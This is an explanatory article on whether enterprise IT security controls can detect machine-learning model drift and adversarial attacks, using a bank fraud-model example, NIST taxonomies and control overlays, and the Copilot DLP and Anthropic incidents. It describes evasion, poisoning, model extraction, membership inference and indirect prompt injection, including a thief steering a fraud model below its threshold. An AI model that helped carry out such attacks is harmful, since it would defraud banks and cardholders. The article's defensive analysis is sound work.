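# Whether existing enterprise IT systems can handle model drift and adversarial attacks

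## What data-protection controls check and how deployed models fail

The existing security and privacy controls on companies' IT systems include passwords and permissions, encryption, software that looks for data leaks, event logs, and dashboards that show whether the servers are up. Many of these controls protect data from people who should not read it.

Many companies now run machine-learning models on their existing IT systems. These models are programs whose behaviour engineers fit to past examples instead of writing it out as rules. A model can fail even when no records have leaked and every server is running normally. Model drift is a deployed model's loss of accuracy as the world, or the model's inputs, move away from its training data. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model err, leak information or misbehave through its inputs or training data. Whether existing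 IT systems can handle either problem depends on what their controls check and how models fail.

### What each control watches

Access control determines which person or program may open which file, database or service. It checks each request and the identity behind it. Repeated failed logins raise an alarm, and so does a request that exceeds an account's permissions, such as when a clerk who may look up balances tries to export the whole customer table.

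Encryption scrambles stored files and network traffic so that nobody without the key can read them. It mainly makes stolen data less useful, and it raises few alerts of its own, such as for an expired certificate, a failed integrity check, or a key request at an odd hour.

Data loss prevention (DLP) looks for sensitive data leaving the organisation and blocks or reports it. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* describes programs that identify sensitive data by predefined rules and then monitor how people use, transmit and store it. *Data Loss Prevention*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, lists three areas to protect: data at rest, in motion and in use. A typical trigger for an alert is an outgoing email containing sixteen digits that pass the checksum for card numbers.

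A security information and event management system, or SIEM, collects logs from other systems and raises alerts from them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *Security Information and Event Management (SIEM) Tool* describes an application that gathers security data from across an information system and presents it through one interface. According to TechTarget's *What is SIEM (security information and event management)?*, the data usually comes from user devices, servers, network equipment, firewalls and antivirus programs. A SIEM raises an alert when activity departs from the norm, such as when one account logs in from Lisbon and Manila within ten minutes. Because it works only from logs, it can't raise an alert about an event that no system records or whose log nobody forwards.

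A web application firewall sits in front of a web server, checks HTTP traffic (the messages between browsers and web servers) against rules, and raises an alarm when a request matches one. *Web Application Firewall*, from the software security foundation OWASP, names two attacks that these rules commonly cover. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants a script in a page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers. *Web Application Firewall*, in the defence catalogue of the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, adds file inclusion and security misconfiguration.

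Service monitoring tracks measures such as response times, error rates, processor load and uptime, and raises an alarm when one of them crosses a limit. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) separate this from checks on the model itself in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers. They use "operational monitoring" for checking whether a system maintains consistent service across its infrastructure, and "functionality monitoring" for checking whether it still works as intended. A model that returns a wrong answer in its usual forty milliseconds passes the operational check but fails the functional one. The report concentrates on generative AI, though they consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning too.

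### A deployed model as a function

Apart from the hardware, a deployed model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI, that predictive systems of this sort still dominate industrial applications, even though generative systems such as chatbots get more attention.

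Suppose a bank uses a model to score one million card payments a day for fraud. The input x is what the bank knows about a payment at the moment of purchase: the amount, type of merchant, country, hour, device and the cardholder's recent habits. The output f(x) is a score between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses any payment that scores above 0.9. The label y is the correct answer: 1 if the payment was fraudulent, 0 if it was legitimate. The bank must decide before it knows y, which it learns from chargebacks, the reversals that follow when a cardholder disputes a payment. In this example, chargebacks arrive weeks or months later. Refused payments produce no chargebacks, so a legitimate payment refused by mistake may never appear in the data as an error.

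Rao and colleagues cite research that found true labels are often late, costly or unavailable after deployment.

After training, f stays as it is until someone retrains it, while customers and criminals change their habits. One can write the payments as a joint distribution, the probability of meeting a payment with features x and true status y, and split it into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

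P(x) gives how common each sort of payment is. P(y|x) gives the chance that a payment of that sort is fraudulent.

Data drift is a change in P(x). TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that once handled up to 70% of queries alone and now passes almost half to human staff. This happened because the company changed its product lines, so customers ask about things the training data never covered. At the bank, data drift might occur during a summer when far more cardholders pay abroad.

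Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now calls for a different answer. TechTarget gives the example of a spam filter. Clumsy grammar used to be a sign of phishing, but phishing emails are now polished and personal, so polished writing no longer means a message is safe.

Concept drift makes a fraud model wrong directly, because the model is in effect an estimate of P(y|x), while data drift may do no harm. If payments abroad become more common but the model judges them well, its accuracy holds. Problems arise when the new payments are of kinds that were rare in the training data. Real cases also tend to mix the two kinds of drift. TechTarget's example of concept drift is a fraud detection system that flags legitimate customers because travel or inflation has changed their buying. That is surely a change in P(x) as well, since those customers now make purchases they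 did not make before. Measures such as the population stability index can quantify a shift in P(x) without labels, but concept drift by definition involves y.

### The attacks in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They base the goals on the main types of violation that security analysts already use. An availability breakdown denies other users timely service from the model. An integrity violation forces predictions that suit the attacker. A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. For generative systems they add misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. Attacks range from white-box, in which the attacker knows the whole system, to black-box, in which the attacker may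 only be able to submit inputs and see the results.

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers and face recognition with printed spectacle frames. They have also fooled financial models that work on tables of figures, as the bank's models do.

Poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns, or in some variants the model itself. It can degrade the model across the board, change its answer on a few chosen cases, or plant a backdoor, a pattern that triggers the attacker's preferred answer whenever it appears in an input. A fraud ring could poison the bank's model by making many small, fully paid purchases of one unusual kind, waiting for the bank to retrain on them as honest, and then using the same pattern with stolen cards. (Whether a ring could afford enough purchases to shift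 a model that trains on a million a day is another matter.)

Retraining is the obvious remedy for drift, but it can also expose a model to poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors in industrial plants that operators often retrain on fresh data because the monitored signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later. The documented poisoning incidents they list, against Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, all affected systems that kept updating on new data.

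In model extraction, an attacker recovers details of a model's architecture or parameters, typically by sending it many queries and studying the answers. The attacker cannot make an exact copy, according to results cited in the taxonomy, but can build a substitute that performs about as well on the task. The attacker can then practice evasion attacks on the substitute.

Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Training lowers a model's error on the examples it trains on, so one common method looks for an unusually small error on a record, which suggests that the record was among them. For a model trained on patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. This is a privacy failure, but it happens without any record being transferred. The attacker only submits queries and receives predictions, so a DLP rule that looks for card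 numbers or patient files has nothing to match.

Prompt injection hides instructions in text to make a language model act against its operator's wishes. It works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw that Vassilev and colleagues liken to the one behind SQL injection. The attacker may type the instructions directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave them in a web page or document that the model will read later. The bank's fraud model is not vulnerable because it reads numbers and categories, but a language model that summarised customers' dispute letters for the bank would be.

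This list does not include drift. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that don't involve an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy, and leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. A firm that addressed every item in the NIST taxonomy would still need a separate plan for drift.

### Two failures without an alarm

Suppose that 20,000 of the bank's million daily payments are small online purchases of digital gift cards. When the bank trained its model, one in a thousand of these was fraudulent, or 20 a day. The model gives these purchases very low fraud scores, so the bank sensibly lets them all through. Then criminals discover that gift cards are easy to resell. Within a month, about 400 of these purchases a day are fraudulent, roughly one in fifty, and they look just like the legitimate ones.

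This is almost pure concept drift. P(y|x) for gift cards has risen about twentyfold, while the number of these purchases has grown by less than 2%, from 20,000 to 20,380. The model still gives them the same low scores. If chargebacks take six weeks, nearly 16,000 additional fraudulent payments go through before the first is labeled as fraud.

None of the controls raises an alert. The payment gateway presents its usual credentials to the model, so access control has no failed login to record. Encryption is intact. The model sends out only scores, which DLP rules do not cover. Every web request is well formed, the logs that reach the SIEM look like last month's, and response times have not changed. Customers will phone before the formal chargebacks arrive, and an attentive fraud team that tallied the calls might catch the pattern in days, without help from any of the controls described above.

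Suppose a thief attempts an evasion attack with card details that cardholders typed into a fake delivery website, so no record has left the bank. He tries to buy a €900 phone late at night, and the bank refuses. With another stolen card, he tries to spend €300 at the same shop in the afternoon, and the payment goes through. He never sees a score, but knowing whether each payment was accepted is enough. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks "decision-based" when the attacker learns only the model's final answer. The thief cannot change the cardholder's history in x, but he can choose the amount, the shop and the hour, and he adjusts them until the score falls below 0.9.

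Each attempt is an ordinary, correctly formatted payment message, and the model processes it at normal speed, exactly as it was trained to. A burst of refusals on a single card might give the thief away, because it would stand out in the payment log and a SIEM that received the log could flag it. A careful thief therefore spreads his attempts over many cards. Most companies' SIEM rules probably focus more on logins than on declined purchases.

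Evasion attacks outside the laboratory are often crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without the optimisation methods common in the research literature. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, some by people in masks and some with deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. A defence that worked only against optimisation-based attacks would therefore miss much of what criminals do.

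### Two claims, and three views of them

People who doubt existing IT systems often conflate the claim that these systems cannot handle drift and adversarial attacks with the claim that their makers designed them only for static data privacy, which means keeping stored records confidential.

The claim that enterprise IT controls were designed to keep stored data private is literally true of only some of them. NIST's practice guide *Data Confidentiality* does focus on identifying and protecting assets against data breaches. But data loss prevention (DLP) also covers data in motion and in use, a web application firewall that stops SQL injection protects a database from tampering as much as from theft, and service monitoring has nothing to do with privacy. None of these controls, as companies ordinarily set them up, compares a model's prediction f(x) with the truth y.

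Even the narrower statement does not settle whether existing systems can handle these failures. Engineers often use tools in ways their makers never planned, and a pipeline that carries login events to a SIEM could also carry fraud scores. A product built for AI security, meanwhile, may fail at the job. The claim that existing systems cannot handle these failures therefore needs evidence of what those systems detect and stop in practice.

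Opinion on whether existing enterprise IT systems can handle drift and adversarial attacks divides roughly three ways. The first view is that they cannot, because a model can fail without producing any event that their controls recognise. The second is that companies can extend the controls they have. NIST has a project under way to help them, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025). A control overlay adds to and adjusts a standard list of security controls for one kind of system. The third view is that the problem is older than the alarm about it, since some firms, above all banks, have monitored their models for decades. Bank supervisors require them to validate and monitor the models they use, which is known as model risk management.

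## The case that existing systems cannot see model failure

Proponents of this view argue that existing controls check who accessed which data and whether a service is running. A model passes both checks even if it has drifted or an attacker has fed it deceptive inputs. The company therefore learns of the failure only after it has harmed its customers or its finances.

Liam Cleary, founder of the consultancy SharePlicity, writes in TechTarget's *Why AI forces security-first governance* that most oversight assumes problems arrive as "loud events" such as breaches, which teams can investigate afterwards. A model, however, "can run normally while its outputs quietly shift". He imagines a system that decides which customers a company should serve first. It passes its security review and suffers no breach or outage. As customers' behaviour changes, the system adapts, and each decision looks reasonable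 on its own. Over time some groups of customers wait longer, the company misses service commitments, and complaints rise, but managers can't find a failure that explains this.

According to an article on the IT news site Techzine, existing security tools concentrate on intruders, malware and anomalies, "not on validating whether AI-generated outputs are true". Security products inspect code for malware and network traffic for suspicious patterns. Access controls govern where data is stored and who may open it, but rarely how employees repackage it. Data loss prevention (DLP) software is designed for email attachments, file transfers and database exports, so it works poorly when an employee pastes a paragraph into a chatbot. These tools also miss poisoned training data, since a poisoned model often works as expected until its trigger appears in an input.

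Neither text recommends discarding the old controls. Techzine calls them very effective against traditional threats. Cleary goes further and writes that the protocols security teams already run for identity, access, monitoring and response "extend naturally to AI governance", which is roughly the second view.

### Who makes the argument

Some of the people who call existing controls inadequate also sell a remedy. Cleary's firm advises companies on security controls, among other things. *Reimagining Data Governance and Security in the Era of AI*, an article in the database trade magazine DBTA, quotes Steven Tiell, head of AI governance advisory at the software company SAS. He considers the usual ways of governing and securing data inadequate for AI's risks.

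Tiell objects that traditional governance stays within engineering and product teams, while AI needs more people involved. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but this is not the silent-failure argument. Heather Gentile, a product director for IBM's watsonx, blames companies for running governance and security as separate disciplines. Omar Khawaja, a security executive at Databricks, blames outdated and fragmented systems with weak access controls and poor records of where data came from. If Khawaja is right, conventional controls done properly would fix a good part of the trouble. All three think something is missing, but each names a different fault, which their own employer offers to fix.

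Ankit Gupta, a senior security engineer at the lender Exeter Finance, has no monitoring product to sell. In *Model drift, data leaks and deepfakes*, Gupta describes a large bank whose fraud model gradually stopped matching its customers' behaviour and began to flag thousands of legitimate transactions. Nobody had attacked or reprogrammed the model, and the bank had to retrain it urgently and at some cost. Gupta doesn't name the bank or give a source, so the story is an illustration rather than evidence.

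### How far the argument holds

The claim that existing controls check only access and uptime fairly describes how companies usually set them up, but the tools can do more. A SIEM, for example, can compare any logged number with its normal range, including a fraud score. The claim also depends on which systems count as "existing systems". If they include the finance department's tally of fraud losses and the call centre's record of complaints, then the bank already has evidence about its model, although the evidence is late and nobody has sorted it.

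The claim that a faulty model passes these checks holds up better for drift than for attacks. A fraud model that engineers trained in March and left alone is the same program in September. When customers' behavior changes, nothing happens on the bank's side that a log could record. Cleary's hypothetical system adapts in production, so a company could at least log its updates. Attackers have to act, and their actions often leave traces. Copying a model usually takes many queries, which a limit on queries per account may catch. Poisoning may require breaking into the system that stores the training data, which access controls may prevent. But access controls cannot stop an attacker who supplies bad examples as an ordinary customer or hides instructions in an email that any outsider could send.

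The claim that models fail silently is the weakest part of the argument. In Cleary's own example, waiting times lengthen, the company breaks commitments and complaints go up, and ordinary help-desk software can record all of these. There is still a gap in who reads which report, because the managers have no reason to connect the complaints with the model.

How soon people notice a failure also depends on the direction of the error. When a model refuses good payments, as in Gupta's story, some angry cardholders will phone the same day, but fraudulent payments that it approves go unnoticed until a cardholder reads a statement. Chargeback labels can reveal only the fraud, because a refused payment cannot produce a chargeback. A bank that relied on chargebacks alone could see its measured fraud losses fall while its model was turning away more and more honest customers.

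### The fraud model, control by control

The bank from the previous section refuses payments that score above 0.9. It faced a twentyfold rise in gift-card fraud and a thief who adjusted his purchases until one went through. The table shows what four of the bank's controls would record in each case.

| Control | During the gift-card drift | During the thief's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DLP | Approvals and refusals go out as usual. No customer file goes anywhere new. | The same. The thief got the card details outside the bank. |
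| SIEM | Normal logins by the payment gateway, and some 380 extra approvals among a million payments. | Scattered refusals at one shop, on different cards. An alert only if the bank forwards its payment log and has written a rule for this pattern. |
| Web application firewall | Well-formed requests that match no attack rule. | Well-formed requests from the gateway. The thief never connects to the bank himself. |
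| Service monitoring | Responses in forty milliseconds, and traffic up by 0.04%. | The same. A refusal counts as a successful response. |

The term "error rate" in the last row is ambiguous. Service dashboards usually show an error rate that counts requests that crashed or timed out, so a confident wrong answer does not raise it. When Gupta recommends that companies watch whether error rates are creeping up, he means the share of wrong predictions. Calculating that share requires labels, and an ordinary service dashboard does not do it.

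Three kinds of record could fill the gap: the model's prediction, its confidence, and the label that arrives later. Each would have helped the bank in quite a different way, though calls for more "visibility" tend to lump them together.

In the gift card case, a daily chart of the model's scores would have stayed flat. The model f does not change, so the distribution of its scores depends only on P(x), the mix of incoming payments. Concept drift changes P(y|x) instead. If the mix hardly moves, the scores hardly move either, however much fraud the mix now contains. Tracking confidence would not have helped the bank, because this model's score is also its confidence. The model keeps giving the fraudulent purchases scores such as 0.02, which means it rates them as almost certainly legitimate.

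The fault shows up only in the labels, which record whether each purchase was fraudulent. The share of fraud among approved gift-card purchases rises from 0.1% to about 2%, which is easy to notice once someone has the figures. Chargebacks provide them after six weeks. The bank could pay to get them sooner by phoning 200 randomly chosen gift-card buyers a day. It would expect to find about four frauds a day, compared with one every five days at the old rate. Gupta also suggests comparing the live model with an independent "shadow" model that runs on fresh data. For the gift cards, this would help only if the shadow model had learned from recent labels, so it would have to wait for the same chargebacks or phone calls.

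The thief's attempts, by contrast, leave a pattern in the predictions. Suppose he tries four cards at the same shop, and the attempts score 0.97, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.86. A log of decisions would contain only three refusals and an approval, which could have many explanations, but a log of scores would also record the steady fall to just under the threshold. An analyst could then write a rule to flag clusters of approvals scoring between 0.85 and 0.9 after refusals at the same merchant.

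The rule would raise plenty of false alarms. In the phishing study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, only about one in 46 of the uncertain samples was an attack of this sort. A thief who happened on a combination that scored 0.3 would also escape the rule. The bank gets the label when the cardholder disputes the payment, and learns from it that the model erred, but not that somebody steered the model into the error.

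A bank that added only scores to its SIEM would therefore have some chance of catching the thief but almost none of catching the gift-card fraud. The silent-failure argument is right that the usual controls record none of the three signals, but it goes too far in implying that monitoring the model's behaviour would make every failure visible.

### What NIST's framework leaves uncovered

In January 2023, NIST released *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI. Its Appendix B compares those risks with the risks of traditional software and contains two lists that are easy to mistake for one.

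One list of risks that are new or greater in AI systems than in traditional software includes the possible need for more frequent maintenance, and for triggers for corrective maintenance, because of "data, model, or concept drift". According to the same list, the correct answers may not exist or may not be available, and engineers find it hard to test AI systems regularly or to decide what to test.

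NIST's other list, which does not include drift, gives things that existing frameworks and guidance are "unable to" do. They cannot "comprehensively address" evasion, model extraction, membership inference, attacks on availability "or other machine learning attacks". They also cannot account for the complex attack surface of AI systems, or deal with models that third parties trained outside an organisation's security controls.

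Appendix B supports the first view more on attacks than on drift, and even on attacks the support is limited. The word "comprehensively" leaves room for partial coverage, and the statement describes only the guidance available before the framework came out at the start of 2023. It is also about written frameworks rather than IT systems. Whether a standard covers evasion doesn't determine whether a bank logs its model's scores or detects an attack. A few lines earlier, NIST suggests that organisations draw on its existing cybersecurity and privacy frameworks for AI as well, so it presumably considers them of some use.

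NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists version 1.0 as under revision, but NIST has not yet replaced the text. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change, according to a notice on NIST's online edition of *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). Those changes do not affect the entries on drift or attacks.

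Other NIST work has filled part of the gap since 2023. The agency has published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and begun its control overlays. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new taxonomy focused on attacks on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with their own tools and permissions. The draft is open for public comment until 18 December.

More recent support for the first view comes from a May 2026 workshop on how organisations should respond when AI systems fail or are attacked. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities took part, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, traditional monitoring of networks, devices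 and identities may not capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs.

This is nearly the same as the silent-failure argument, and it comes from people with no single product in common. It is still a workshop's informed opinion that existing systems "may not capture" these failures, which is weaker evidence than a test that ran an attack past a SIEM and counted the alerts would be.

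NIST is considering a two-part update of its incident-response guide, with a Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended behaviour. Harm from drift would presumably belong in Part B. Even if drift did trigger an alarm, the people who watch the SIEM in many companies would not regard a fraud model whose learned patterns are out of date as an incident for them to handle.

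### Copilot and the confidential label

Two incidents with first-hand accounts come close to the argument, though neither is a case of drift or of an attack.

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an assistant that answers questions from a user's emails and files. A company can label an email as confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label. On 21 January 2026, customers first reported that Copilot was ignoring the policy for some messages. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes the service advisory of 3 February, in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders "even though confidential labels are set in place". By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix.

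The administrator of one affected organisation's account, who wrote the article, did not notice the fault until a reader mentioned it in a comment. The administrator then sent a message labelled confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The repair had already arrived by then, so the test shows only how the policy works when the software applies it.

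Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* quotes a later statement in which Microsoft said that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", while conceding that Copilot had not behaved as intended. The claim about access controls is plausible. Access control checks whether a user may open a message, and people may normally open their own sent mail and drafts, so the summaries would usually have gone to someone who could already read the originals. The claim about data protection policies is harder to accept, because Copilot did not follow the DLP policies that applied to it.

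The incident shows that a DLP rule for an AI assistant works only if the assistant's own software applies it everywhere, and that an administrator may get no warning when it doesn't. It provides little evidence about whether existing controls can detect model failure, because the model did its job of summarising what it received. The failure was in confidentiality, which DLP exists to protect, and Microsoft fixed it with an ordinary software update.

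### A month of worse answers at Anthropic

In the other incident, Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, gave worse answers to some users in August and early September 2025. Anthropic found three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again for follow-up questions. Some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

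A second bug, which Anthropic introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to words that should hardly ever appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting. The third bug involved a fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips, and sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August and deployed the fix for the routing error on 4 September, thirty days after the error began. The company checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and releases them to small groups first, but the evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When complaints jumped on 29 August,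 nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy controls that restrict when engineers may read users' conversations also slowed the diagnosis.

Conventional engineering faults caused all of this. It was not drift, because the world had not diverged from Claude's training data. A log of which servers handled which requests would probably have shown the misrouting, if anyone had known to look for it. Anthropic is also not representative of companies with twenty years of inherited IT.

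The postmortem documents the first view's central claim, that a service can keep answering while a growing share of its answers gets worse. It also counts against the assumption that tests made for models will catch what older controls miss, because Anthropic had such tests but heard about the problem from its users. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and asked users to keep reporting bad answers.

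## The case that existing security controls can be extended

People who want to extend existing controls argue that a model is software. It runs on servers, reads data and answers requests, and companies already employ people to secure programs that do those things. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page explaining the agency's overlay project, proposes to manage the risks of AI with "methods similar to those required for any type of software". On this view, a company should keep its existing security programme and add to it, since a model is hardly safer than the server it runs on.

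According to an article on the legal and business site Mondaq, AI mainly exposes weaknesses that companies already had, such as service accounts with too many permissions and incomplete lists of devices. The article concedes that traditional monitoring often misses prompts and other interactions with models, and that many companies send no AI activity to their SIEM. Drift is not among the nine areas of weakness it covers.

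### Integrity and intrusion detection since the 1980s

The claim that enterprise systems protect only the privacy of stored data largely fits the computer security criteria that the US Department of Defense wrote in the early 1980s, mainly to keep classified information from people without clearance. David Clark and David Wilson replied in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that businesses worried more about fraud and error. A company wants to know that nobody has improperly altered its accounts, even if the accounts aren't especially secret. Clark and Wilson borrowed two practices from bookkeeping. Employees may change data only through approved procedures that keep the records consistent, as double entry does, and no one may carry out a whole transaction alone.

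Official standards now cover integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Under FIPS 199, which NIST issued in 2004, US federal agencies rate the potential harm from losing each one as low, moderate or high.

So the word "only" is wrong, but this supports the case less than one might expect. Integrity here means that data and programs change only in authorised ways. Security teams often check it with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the bank from the earlier sections hashed its fraud model in March and again in September, the two hashes would match, and the model would pass the check throughout the wave of gift-card fraud.

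Intrusion detection is a better precedent. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning, then at the research institute SRI International, started from the hypothesis that an intruder uses a computer abnormally. Her proposed system keeps a profile of each user's past activity, such as logins per hour, and compares new log records with it. One of her statistical tests takes the mean m and the standard deviation s of past observations and treats a new observation x as abnormal if

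|x − m| > d · s

The analyst chooses d, the number of standard deviations from the mean that triggers an alarm. If the mean m and standard deviation s are right, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to 1/d² for any distribution, which is 6.25% for d = 4. For most real data the chance is much lower.

The formula can be applied to more than logins. Suppose the bank uses it to monitor the daily number of gift-card purchases, with d = 4. The usual number is 20,000, and if customers buy independently of each other, s is about √20,000, or 141. The alarm then goes off only if the number changes by more than 566, so the 380 purchases the criminals add don't trigger it.

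Now suppose the bank applies the same test to the daily number of gift-card purchases that turn out to be fraudulent. Here m is 20 and s is about 4.5, so any day with 38 or more raises an alarm. The criminals reach 400, but the bank won't have that figure until the chargebacks arrive six weeks later. A technique from 1987 can therefore catch this kind of concept drift if someone supplies the labels. In practice, extending a control largely means keeping the method and changing the data it receives.

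### SP 800-53 and its overlays

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 catalogues roughly a thousand security and privacy controls and enhancements. US federal agencies must choose their controls from it. Many contractors must also implement it under federal procurement rules and the government's cloud programme, FedRAMP, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. Other companies use it voluntarily.

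Each entry has a code. For example, SI-04 is system monitoring, in the family "System and Information Integrity". SI-04(02) is an enhancement of it that calls for automated tools to analyse events almost as they happen. Some entries contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for weaknesses.

No organisation needs the whole catalogue. A companion document, SP 800-53B, selects a starting set, or baseline, for each of three levels of system impact (low, moderate and high). The moderate baseline has nearly three hundred entries and suits systems whose failure would do serious but not severe or catastrophic harm.

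An overlay adapts the list of security controls to one technology or setting. It can add controls, change their wording, fill in blanks left in the text, or explain how a control applies to equipment it was not originally written for. NIST designed the AI overlays to work with the controls an organisation already has, and organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

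### The draft overlay for predictive models

NIST (2026), an annotated outline for a workshop on 14 January, showed what such an overlay might contain. The outline covers organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, such as the bank's fraud model. NIST staff match the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to controls in SP 800-53, identify the controls that organisations presumably already have, and then tailor the controls to particular uses.

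The outline gives two example uses. In one, a model uses sensor data to predict which machines will break down, and the organisation updates it with the repairs that proved necessary. In the other, a model screens job applicants' CVs, and the organisation updates it after interviews and hires. As with the bank's refused payments, the organisation doesn't learn which rejections were wrong, because applicants rejected by the model are never interviewed or hired.

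NIST assumes the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and has implemented the moderate baseline. A company with weak passwords and no list of its servers would have to implement nearly three hundred controls before reaching the overlay's starting point. NIST plans to revisit the assumption and has asked reviewers for alternatives.

The outline gives details for eleven example controls. Five are already in the moderate baseline and six are not.

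| Control | In the moderate baseline? | Ordinary purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Yes | Give each account only the rights that its task needs |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Keep an approved description of how the system is set up |
| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Yes | Study the effects of a change before making it |
| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Look for known weaknesses |
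| SI-04(02), Automated Tools for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Analyse system events as they happen |
| SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Have developers work out how someone might attack the system |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | No | Have developers set quality measures and meet them |
| SA-15(08), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Have developers learn from similar systems |
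| SC-05(03), Denial-of-Service Detection and Monitoring | No | Watch for attempts to overwhelm the system |
| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Stop information from leaving, and test that this works |
| SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Notice commands that nobody authorised |

All eleven controls that NIST adapts come from the existing SP 800-53 catalogue, which favours the view that existing controls can be extended. NIST doesn't change the requirement in any of them. It fills in one blank, the scanning frequency in RA-05, by recommending scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and then at intervals that depend on the risk. The rest of what it adds is explanatory discussion. However, the list is illustrative. NIST names another 48 controls for possible inclusion without describing how to adapt them, and it invites proposals for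 controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

### Six controls at the bank

For AC-06, least privilege, NIST recommends that organisations consider giving training pipelines, prediction services and monitoring tools separate identities, each with access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. At the bank, the payment gateway could then request a score but could not write to the training data, so a criminal who stole the gateway's credentials could not insert poisoned examples directly. This control would not stop the fraud ring's fully paid purchases.

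Under CM-02, the organisation keeps a baseline configuration. NIST extends this from servers and operating systems to machine-learning libraries, model architectures, data pipelines and the files that configure the model. When fraud losses rise, the bank can compare the running system with its approved baseline and rule out an accidental version change. This would not find the gift-card problem, but it would save the investigators some time.

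Impact analysis (CM-04) takes place before a change is made. NIST warns that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behaviour, and it expands the analysis to cover both that behaviour and the data pipeline. Anthropic's load-balancing change of August 2025 is the kind of routine change this analysis is meant to cover, though the engineers might well not have foreseen its effect.

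SC-05(03) usually concerns floods of traffic that make a service unavailable. NIST's draft discussion extends it to corrupted data, uncontrolled queries and small alterations to inputs that degrade a model's performance. It also covers an organisation that overwhelms its own system by updating the model without limit. Activity outside known parameters or performance thresholds should trigger notifications and a response. This could help against model extraction, but the thief's four attempts at one shop stay far below any sensible limit.

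SC-07(10) extends the idea behind data loss prevention to what a deployed model reveals about its algorithms and training data through ordinary use. NIST suggests tests for these leaks, including whether an attacker can plant data in the model to make it reveal more. Data loss prevention software doesn't do this kind of testing, so the bank could hire testers to query the fraud model as a criminal would and measure how well they can reconstruct its decisions.

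SI-04(02) is the most ambitious of the six. Under the draft, monitoring tools track all activity associated with a deployed model. Automated methods detect attempts at poisoning and evasion, as well as responses outside the model's usual range, which may mean that someone is trying to extract information. The right people receive alerts according to thresholds the organisation sets. The bank's rule for flagging approvals just under 0.9 after refusals at the same merchant would be a modest attempt at this, and NIST does not name a better method.

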